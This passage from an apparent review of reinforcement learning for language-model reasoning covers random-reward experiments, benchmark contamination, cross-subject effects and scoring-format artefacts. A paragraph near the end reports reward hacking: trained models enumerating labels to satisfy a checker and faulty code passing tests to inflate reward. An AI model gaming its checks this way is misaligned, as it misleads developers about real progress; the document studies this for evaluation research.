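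Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this with two versions of OLMo 2. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding more carefully chosen, task-focused text. Both versions trained on the same solutions with the same random rewards, then answered newly generated arithmetic problems. With solutions written by the earlier version, the later version improved by 4.5 points on average and the earlier one by 0.6. With solutions written by the later version, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The quality of the solutions can't explain these differences between the versions, and the models can't have memorised the problems.

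Each average covers 16 runs whose gains varied widely. In the group with a mean gain of 4.5 points, one run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The 13.7-point mean gain is better evidence, since it is still nearly 12 points without the best run.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, some runs still improved greatly, the best from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. This makes sense if training mainly helps the model use a skill it already has and the instruction is enough to trigger it.

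These explanations are compatible. Qwen had almost certainly seen MATH500, its starting score was too low, and random rewards can sometimes bring out abilities that a model has learned but rarely uses. Each would make a reward look more useful than it is, and testing only one model family can hide all three.

### Newer evidence and other subjects

Most of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. Shao and colleagues limit their claim that training brings out existing abilities to runs of that scale. The experiments provide evidence about particular recipes and baselines from 2025, but little about what reinforcement learning can do in a much larger model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes reinforcement learning as central to building language models that reason well.

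Even among the small models, some gains held on new questions. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, Open Reasoner Zero, trained with reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 3.3% to 19.7% on AIME 2024 and from 0.0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025. It also beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned model on five of the six tests. These results, along with DeepScaleR's and the steady improvement on new arithmetic, rule out the idea that reinforcement learning works only on memorised tests.

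Rewards can create a kind of overfitting, because a model learns to produce whatever the checking program accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models should find a general rule but are graded only on how they label the examples. Models trained with reinforcement learning often listed the labels one by one instead, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In another study, faulty code could pass the programming tests, which inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points but barely affected accuracy on separate tests. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of progress, even when the model has never seen the final test.

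Mathematics training can also affect a model's performance in other subjects. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with faulty rewards fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. Because the rewards were faulty, this result is a poor guide to ordinary training, but it shows that developers who track only mathematics scores could miss a loss of general ability.

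Gains outside the training subject also need careful interpretation. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of them comes only from the format of the answer. Suppose a model picks the right option for 60% of science questions, but puts its answer in the box where the scoring program looks only 70% of the time. It scores 42%. If mathematics training teaches it to box every answer, it scores 60% without having learned any science. This is useful to anyone who uses such a program, but it isn't better reasoning. Researchers can separate the two effects by scoring the original model with a program that also finds answers outside the box, or by first showing the model a few examples of the right format.
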